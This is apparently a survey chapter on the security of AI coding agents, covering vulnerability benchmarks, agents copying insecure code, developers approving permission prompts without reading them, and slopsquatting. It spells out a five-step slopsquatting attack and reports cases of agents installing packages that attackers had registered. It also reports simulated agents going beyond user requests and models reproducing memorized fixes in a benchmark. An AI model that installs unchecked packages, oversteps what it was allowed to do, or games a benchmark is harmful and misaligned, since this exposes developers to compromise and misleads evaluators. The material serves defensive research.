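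Of the 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six agents and 252 by none. Fable 5 alone solved 113 securely. Different models therefore avoid different flaws, and a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. Combining the six agents would yield at most 198 secure solutions, because reaching that number would require always choosing the right solution from the six.

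Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, and they used that model to help write the tests and specifications. The model's middling score does not suggest that this gave it an advantage. Other benchmarks that use past vulnerabilities have produced similar or lower rates. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues took features that programmers had originally implemented insecurely in Python projects, removed them, and asked agents to write them again. The agent that most often produced working code did so on 57% of the 186 tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of them. On SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 C and C++ tasks, the best of the combinations tested reached 23.8%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

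### Veracode's 56% and LSCBench's 25%

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a much higher average security pass rate of 56%. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells tools that find flaws in code, so it has an interest in the subject, but it has described its method in some detail.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 short tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Each task contains an unfinished function, which the model can complete securely or insecurely, and a comment describing what the function should do. The prompts do not mention security. Veracode runs its own static analyser on the completed code and reports whether the code is syntactically valid, which it nearly always is, but not whether it does what the comment describes. The Next Web's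 *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that the tests use models alone, without an agent's tools or human review.

Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and 12% on log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Veracode suggests that the first two require a familiar pattern, whereas the others require the model to follow a user's input through the program. In the published breakdowns, general-purpose models averaged 52% and coding models 51%, which cannot combine to the headline figure of 56%, so the breakdowns presumably cover a different set of models.

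The 56% and the 25% can both be correct because they describe different tests. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a best result, since the six agents in LSCBench had an average joint rate of 21%. Most of the rest probably comes from how the tasks were chosen and graded. Veracode uses short exercises and checks each for one weakness. Wu and colleagues use flaws from real projects, and an agent must pass all the tests for each case, on average 11 functional tests and 7 security tests.

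The benchmarks also differ greatly in the amount of code, but its effect is less clear. In LSCBench, the joint rate was higher on the largest tasks than on the smallest for three models and lower for three others.

Which benchmark gives the higher score depends on the weakness. On SQL injection, Veracode's pass rate is 83% and LSCBench's joint rate is 19.4%. On cross-site scripting, Veracode's rate is 15% and LSCBench's is 31.5%. LSCBench is therefore not simply a harder version of Veracode's test, and a fixed conversion between their scores would not make sense.

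Some tests give results well above both. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes a run on the 28 BaxBench applications in a single framework, without any security reminder. The model produced 26 working programs, and 17 of the 28 (61%) both worked and resisted the exploits. The security tests did not finish for five programs, so the true rate may be lower.

### Flaws that agents copy from existing code

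The security of an agent's code also depends on the project it works in. Pearce and colleagues had found that secure or vulnerable examples in the prompt changed what Copilot wrote. Agents find such examples themselves when they explore a repository. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the effect in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in the security of the existing code.

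Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. For each pair, they removed a passage that had once contained a memory flaw and located code elsewhere in the project that did something similar. This code contained the necessary safety check in one version of the project but not in the other. After the agent wrote the missing passage, the researchers ran the program on an input that had triggered the original flaw.

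Averaged over five agents, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure projects than in the secure ones. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which, with five attempts at each task, produced 91 secure solutions out of 100 in the secure projects and 42 out of 100 in the insecure ones.

Because the tasks in each pair were identical, the results are good evidence that the existing code caused the difference. It is less certain that the difference would be as large elsewhere, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which similar code existed, used only 20 of them, and tested functionality only by checking that the program compiled. The C and C++ tasks also have no neutral version, so their results cannot separate the harm done by bad examples from the benefit of good ones.

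A second experiment did have a neutral version. Agents built 24 web applications in each of four frameworks (96 tasks), either in an empty project or next to finished applications that they did not need. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, a total gap of 7.8. Flaws of types that did not apply to the new application had a small and inconsistent effect, so the agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than a general standard of care. The gap may be smaller than in the C and C++ projects because these agents could ignore the neighbouring code, whereas the agents in those projects had to read the code around the missing passage.

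When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately to explain their choices, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison. The agents rarely warned the user without being asked about the code. Claude Opus 5.5 gave warnings most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did.

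Sun and colleagues fear a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next. They tested only one step of this cycle, so how far it would go is unknown. Their results still give a reason to fix old flaws before letting agents extend a project.

### Hard cases and missing instructions

These benchmarks probably make agents' code look less secure than it is in everyday use, because their designers choose tasks in which a flaw is likely and usually do not tell the agent to write secure code.

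To build LSCBench, Wu and colleagues ranked candidate CVEs by the number of files and lines changed in the real fix and by the size of the project, then took the hardest in each language. For the final set, they gave priority to the most serious types of weakness. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues are stricter still and keep a task only if a static analyser finds a flaw in a test model's solution. This filter makes sense for a benchmark that compares defences, since tasks that every model already solves securely can't show whether a defence helps, but it makes the absolute score almost meaningless.

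The joint rate therefore does not estimate how much AI-written code is vulnerable. Much code has no bearing on security, and reviewers may catch flaws before publication, so estimates for published applications have to come from studies of those applications. These benchmarks also cannot show that agents are less careful than people. SusVibes and LSCBench consist of tasks in which the original code was vulnerable, so that code's joint pass rate is zero by design. They do show that agents often repeat mistakes that people have made in real projects.

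Wu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with four models after adding one sentence that asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% (111 tasks) to 46.2% (208 tasks), GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. Functional pass rates changed by at most 3.2 points. The objection is thus partly right, because one sentence substantially raised the joint rate for three of the four models. But even the best model failed more than half of the tasks, and the added sentence did little to prevent information exposure or server-side request forgery.

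Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect, probably because their standard prompt already contained a general security reminder. They tested more specific guidance with Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5%, but the share that were functional fell from 57% to 50%. Some programs became secure, while others that had been both functional and secure stopped working.

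Instructions also reduce the copying of flaws but don't end it. With a general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in all its attempts in the secure C and C++ projects, but in only 68% of its attempts in the insecure ones. When Sun and colleagues made the common and apparently harmless request that agents follow the project's existing structure and style, the gap between secure and insecure projects widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

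A security reminder takes little effort to add and is worth including, but it does not replace testing. A developer who is confident in the assistant may also see no need to add one.

### Improvement during 2026

The best evidence of progress comes from a public ranking run by Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents. The ranking is based on SusVibes, with an added instruction to follow good security practice. At the end of May 2026, the highest joint rate in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor. By September, several newer entries had passed it. The highest, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 37.4%, compared with 19.6% for Fable 5 (Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 34.1%, compared with 20.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Compagna, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, 2026).

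Some of this gain comes from code that works more often. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests in 67.6% of tasks and Astra in 82.1%. The share of working solutions that were also secure rose from about 30% to 42%, a smaller improvement than in the joint rate.

SusVibes uses public code, so a model may score higher by reproducing an official fix it saw during training. Endor Labs looks for signs of this, such as a long comment copied word for word, and deducts the points. The deductions were much larger for Fable 5 than for Fable 5.1. With remembered fixes counted, the score rises from 31.8% to 41.3%, about half the rise after deductions. Memory affects the comparison between the two OpenAI models less, because Endor Labs confirmed only one case of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. Memory can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced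 the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

The harness also affects the score. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor. A gap that large is a reason to compare models only within the same harness, as both of Compagna's comparisons do.

Veracode, by contrast, reports almost no progress, with an average of 55% in its first report and 56% in 2026. The Next Web notes that the top score fell from 72% to 68%. The average covers many models, so it can stay flat while a few leading ones improve. Veracode's report also came out before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and LSCBench's results include neither model. Sun and colleagues tested Astra on the C and C++ tasks, and its code was still much less secure when the surrounding code was insecure.

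## Experiments with developers who use assistants

Benchmarks leave out the developer, who may correct an assistant's mistakes or refuse a dangerous command. Safety depends heavily on these checks up to L3, where a person still approves risky steps. Experiments with people test how well they work. The first, from 2022, used tools that could only write code, while newer studies also examine how developers supervise an agent's actions.

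### Two experiments from 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model that predates the coding agent of the same name, and 14 to work without one. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. Two researchers graded each solution.

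| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C, where Perry and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the right folder name, but such a path can still lead outside that folder.

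The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and combined all five tasks, the assistant's effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). For the database task, they report in the text that 7% of the unassisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, but their table lists 21%. The difference from the assisted group's 36% is significant only if the lower figure is right.

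On every task, the assisted participants also gave their solutions higher average security ratings than the unassisted participants gave theirs. Within the assisted group, people with secure solutions trusted the assistant less than those with insecure ones did, and 87% of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. Distrust may have led people to check the code, or people who knew more about security may have had reason to distrust the assistant.

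In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found that using an assistant did little or no harm to security. They gave 58 people, nearly all of them students, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, with 11 functions that store and change items in memory. Half of the participants received suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then read all the programs together, without knowing which group each program came from, and counted the security flaws.

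Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine, to check whether the assisted group produced at most 10% more severe flaws per line of code than the unassisted group. They did not test whether the two groups differed. The assisted group stayed within the limit for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result was borderline for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09), partly because it wrote longer programs.

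People in the assisted group wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as flawed as their own code. But they did not reliably filter out the model's mistakes. Most of the bugs that let an assisted program use memory it had already released first appeared in a suggestion.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found harm in Python and JavaScript, where a secure solution often depended on knowing the right library or setting. They found no clear effect in C, the only language that Sandoval and colleagues tested. In the Sandoval study, programmers without an assistant already averaged about two severe flaws per function, which left less room for an assistant to make things worse. The tools also differed. One group asked for code in a separate window and could copy whole answers, while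 the other received short completions inside the program it was writing.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Students made up 85% of the participants in the first and almost all of those in the second. The programs were small exercises not meant for actual use, and the models could neither run code nor search a project.

### Noticing insecure code

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it, in random order. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to connect a program to a user's Gmail account. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an older model. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail task to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

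No solution in either group was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. For example, none of the connection code checked that the certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. Few developers realised that their code was insecure. They said so after 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore confirms that developers are overconfident, but does not show that the assistant caused this. Because everyone failed the overall security standard, that measure could not have shown any harm from Copilot.

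Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code's security. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol but only 42% of the missing server checks, and it missed three of the flaws in the Gmail code altogether.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes similar behaviour in 14 observed coding sessions. Two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the generated code would let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether anything else was wrong. The other 12 participants either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained flaws.

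Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed four pull requests while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at those passages longer but did not review them more thoroughly overall.

Agents make review harder because they produce more code at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

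### Answering permission prompts

Code review comes too late to stop a harmful command, so developers' answers to permission prompts also matter. Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate this high does not prove that people approve without reading. If five of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. To tell them apart, one has to know whether they approved the dangerous requests. Users also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to security, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task.

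At a 97% approval rate, users approve about 32 prompts for every one they refuse, which is tedious. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which Anthropic sees as a sign that they approve permission prompts reflexively. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so this comparison is weak evidence. The approval rate also excludes requests that users never see. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

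Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence on the subject, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was obviously dangerous, whereas an attacker would probably disguise it. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the test at random. If it did not, the decline over a session may partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts. The company also published the result to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check.

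A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. People without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their request (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that there were 113 participants and that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

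Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. None of these samples is representative.

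This inattention is partly selective. Three quarters of respondents (76.6%) told Salerno and colleagues that they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Reading also carries risk, because an agent can expose the secrets in a file it reads. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet or outside tools.

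That survey also suggests that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Awareness alone does not seem to protect developers, but this does not show that it makes them careless, since those who had heard of problems may differ in other ways.

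### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People may miss an assistant's mistakes for two reasons. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without looking for evidence against it. Checking takes effort and seldom finds a mistake if the assistant is usually right, so people check less. The second is that they may settle for a weaker test, such as whether the program runs. In the study by Perry and colleagues, one participant submitted insecure signing code after testing that it gave correct results.

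Approval fatigue comes from repetition, so even a developer who doubts the agent can develop it. After 50 harmless requests that each interrupted other work, the developer may stop reading them and click "approve" just to clear the prompt. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

Much of the support for these explanations comes from other fields. Studies of Android users found that they paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Research on security warnings found that people notice a warning less the more often they see it. Research on automation found that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with other tasks. These findings plausibly apply to coding, but a developer who has chosen a task and can read code is in a different position from someone installing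 a phone app.

The evidence for automation bias in coding is mixed. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant were more confident, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect. The main measurement of approval fatigue is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, and the surveys add only developers' self-reports. None of these studies counted how many truly dangerous requests professionals approve in their daily work.

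Developers who approve an agent's actions without reading them can also still supervise it. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting may work well for keeping an agent on task, but it is less suited to security, because it cannot recover a password that has already been stolen. In the survey, 65% of developers cited a misunderstood task as a reason for stepping in, and 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

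Paying closer attention to approval prompts would not solve the whole problem, because some prompts do not contain the information needed to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show.

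## Experiments on the packages that assistants choose

When an assistant asks permission to install a package, the package's name does not show who published it or whether it existed a week ago. Researchers have therefore tested which packages and versions assistants choose, and whether checking those choices against the registry can block dangerous ones before any code runs.

### From an invented name to running code

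Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, often because the name is what such a package would plausibly be called. Slopsquatting turns this mistake into an attack. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term in 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names. The attack, as Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes it, has these steps:

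1. An attacker puts programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names they invent.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer later asks a similar question, and a model gives the same name.
4. The developer or an agent installs the package from the registry.
5. The package's code runs on the developer's machine.

The attacker never contacts the victim and needs no special access to the model, only an email address to publish on PyPI or npm, neither of which reviews first uploads. An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it, because the install command fails with an error. The model must also invent the same name repeatedly, because a name it invents only once is useless to an attacker.

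In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. A command of that name exists, but it belongs to a package with a different name. Lanyado published an empty package as huggingface-cli, and the registry recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A research project at Alibaba included the invented name in its installation instructions.

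Lanyado's test showed that an invented package name can attract downloads, but not how many of those downloads came from a model's advice. Registries also count downloads by automated mirrors and security scanners, and people may have guessed the name because it matches a real command. That match also makes the name unusually favourable for an attacker.

### How often models invent package names

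Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) provided the baseline in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 code samples. According to Churilov's summary, an average of 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open models were invented names. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these names were each produced by only one model.

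Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models and the same set of almost 40,000 questions, about half from Stack Overflow and half written by a language model. Each model answered each question once, which produced 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript. A program then extracted package names from the install commands and import statements.

It is hard to tell which of these names are invented, partly because a package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. Python code imports the package opencv-python as "cv2", for example. Lists of existing packages also go out of date. The first three versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import names as inventions and relied on lists from 2025.

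For the fourth version, in November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries. Each registry offers two independent ways to look up a name. Churilov used both in two rounds, almost a day apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four lookups agreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

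| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invented name | Refused or empty answers | Share of remaining answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

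The rates per mention fall between the best model's rate in the 2024 study (3.59%) and the average for commercial models in that study (5.2%). DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer an outlier. But the comparison over time is rough, because Churilov corrected only the 2026 figures. Under the older method, the same five models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%, close to the 2024 commercial average. The results are better evidence that a leading open model has caught up with commercial models than that commercial models have improved.

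All five models invented package names more often for questions written by a model than for those from Stack Overflow, and more often in Python than in JavaScript. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov also left out smaller models, which many people run on their own computers.

### Rates per mention and per answer

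The rate per mention is the share of all package names in a model's answers that are invented. The rate per answer is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per answer.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both received 39,969 questions. GPT-5.4-mini's answers contained 982 invented names among about 19,600 package mentions (5.02%), and Haiku's contained 1,098 among about 30,200 (3.63%). GPT-5.4-mini had the lower rate per answer, because about 860 of its answers and 935 of Haiku's contained an invented name.

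The main reason is that GPT-5.4-mini declined almost a third of the questions or returned no usable code for them, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Without those answers, its rate rises to 3.1%, above Haiku's 2.4%. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so neither rate measures its performance at higher settings.

The rate per answer can also be higher than the rate per package. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested older models with 1,000 questions each. DeepSeek-Coder invented 8.4% of the packages it named, but 11.6% of its answers contained at least one invention. CodeLlama invented 6.3% of its packages, but only 2.7% of its answers contained an invention, because all 63 inventions were in 27 answers. A developer who wants to know how often a request exposes a project to slopsquatting needs the rate per answer,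 preferably with refusals excluded.

### Who registers the invented names

An attacker could reach many users without registering thousands of package names. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, including 104 that all five models produced. These 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. A package registered under one of them could reach users of models from four companies.

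However, attackers could not register all 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm reserved for one organisation, and PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spelling variants as identical. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the list in April 2026, PyPI's security team replied that 41 of the Python names were available to register. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 JavaScript names were available.

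A day after the disclosure, Churilov's list of shared names ended up in a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November. This unplanned experiment let Churilov compare registrations of published and unpublished names. Churilov chose the method of analysis before checking the registries.

Over about six months, somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The main test compared 87 published names with 101 unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented. None of the published names and two of the unpublished ones were registered, so publication had no detectable effect on registration.

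This result does not show that publishing such lists is safe. Churilov calculated that the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and Churilov knew of one public copy of the repository.

Most of the 25 registrations may be innocent. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an openly declared name reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22 packages. They may be ordinary new projects, precautions by defenders or attacks.

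The models also suggested at least 23 package names that attackers had used to host malware before the experiment. The registries had since removed the malware, and most of the names no longer led to a usable package.

Churilov counts a package name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model produced it. If an attacker had registered the name a month earlier, the same mistake would count as a correct reference to a real package. The live check excluded 161 candidate names because their packages already existed. Many of those packages are probably legitimate. If attackers registered more of the names that models invent, the measured rate of invention would fall even though the danger would rise.

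In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) looked for such cases with small models that developers can run locally. Their detector flagged 179 package references as suspicious, and half of the names already existed on PyPI. Those packages were not necessarily malicious, because the detector relied mostly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page. At least one of the flagged names belongs to a legitimate Mozilla project. Also, more than a third of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes.

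### Agents that can search the registry

Churilov's models had to answer from memory, whereas an agent can look up a package before naming it. If it tries to install a package that does not exist, it gets an error and can correct itself. Searching could therefore prevent many harmless mistakes, but it protects less once an attacker has registered the name, because the search then finds a package.

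Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents look up the version of a package. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each attempted 60 tasks three times. Each task called for a feature without mentioning any dependency. A run counted as outdated if the agent's dependency declaration excluded the latest release of the package.

| Source of the dependency | Outdated runs, Opus 5.5 | Outdated runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
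|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| Total | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals exclude runs in which the agent did not use the expected package. They also depend heavily on GitHub Actions, ready-made steps used in many build pipelines. Without GitHub Actions, the shares fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. No standard command adds such a step to a project, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. In one case they chose version 4 of a step that had reached version 7. In Python and JavaScript, they mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release.

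In the Java tasks, the agents did not always search when they could. Opus consulted the Java registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. In one run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database package but chose an older one "for predictability".

Outdated packages are not always vulnerable. An older study cited by Sharma and colleagues found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, but some of the agents' choices of old versions were sensible. For example, both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. The tasks were written for the experiment, so the results do not measure how often vulnerable versions reach real pull requests.

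In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested agents with setup instructions that pointed to misspelled packages, untrusted registries or vulnerable versions. According to *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), the tests covered four harnesses, seven models and 12 attack scenarios, and no combination of harness and model detected a vulnerable version. Whether agents detected the other attacks depended on the combination, so a model that is cautious in one product may not be in another.

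Researchers have also seen agents outside the laboratory install packages with previously unclaimed names. Many websites now publish information for AI agents in a file called llms.txt. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in such files on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that the researchers registered a package name that one company's documentation pointed to, and a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour. The agent got the name from documentation rather than inventing it, but the case shows that agents in real companies may install a package published only shortly before.

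### Blocking bad declarations

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy, a program called YUL that runs inside the harness. When an agent tries to save a list of dependencies, YUL looks up each one in its registry. If a version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and returns the number of the latest release, and the agent tries again. With YUL installed, the Opus agent again began with an outdated version in 42 runs, and it ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). The DeepSeek agent began with an outdated version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%).

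Sharma and colleagues call this a guarantee, but it did not hold in five runs. In two, the outdated version was in a part of the file that YUL could not interpret. In one, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correction as a possible prompt injection.

DeepSeek expressed this suspicion in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, although it often accepted the correction after checking it. The suspicion was reasonable because YUL's message named a release newer than the model's training data, and OpenCode presented the message as an ordinary error without identifying who wrote it. Claude Code instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, and Opus followed them without objection. A safety check that sends text to the model therefore needs a way to show that the text is genuine.

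The rule behind YUL can also lead agents to install malware. The latest release contains the latest fixes, but if an attacker has taken over a trusted package, it also contains the malware. Some projects wait several days before adopting updates so that others have time to discover such a takeover, whereas YUL, as tested, pushes agents to adopt a release as soon as it appears. A better rule might require the newest release that has been public for some minimum time, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

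YUL also rejects packages that do not exist. In their one demonstration of this, Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, and YUL blocked the change. They did not measure how often the agents would otherwise have invented a name.

### Preventing invented names during generation

PackMonitor works earlier and stops the model from writing an invented name. A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Once the model writes a Python install command, PackMonitor compares the beginning of the package name with a list of all 706,618 packages on PyPI at the time, and gives any token that could not lead to a listed name a probability of zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

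Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. The number of invented packages in install commands fell to zero for all five, which follows from the method as long as the list is correct. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on a standard programming test did not change, but PackMonitor acts only on install commands, so this test was unlikely to reveal any harm.

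The alternatives did not eliminate invented package names. Liu and colleagues gave the models lists of relevant packages (retrieval), which reduced the number of names DeepSeek-Coder invented from 155 to 132 but raised Qwen2.5-Coder's from 18 to 20. When DeepSeek-Coder checked its own answers, 113 invented names remained. Retraining was more effective on a different set of questions, where it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, the retrained model solved 45.7% of the problems in the programming test, down from 72.6% before retraining.

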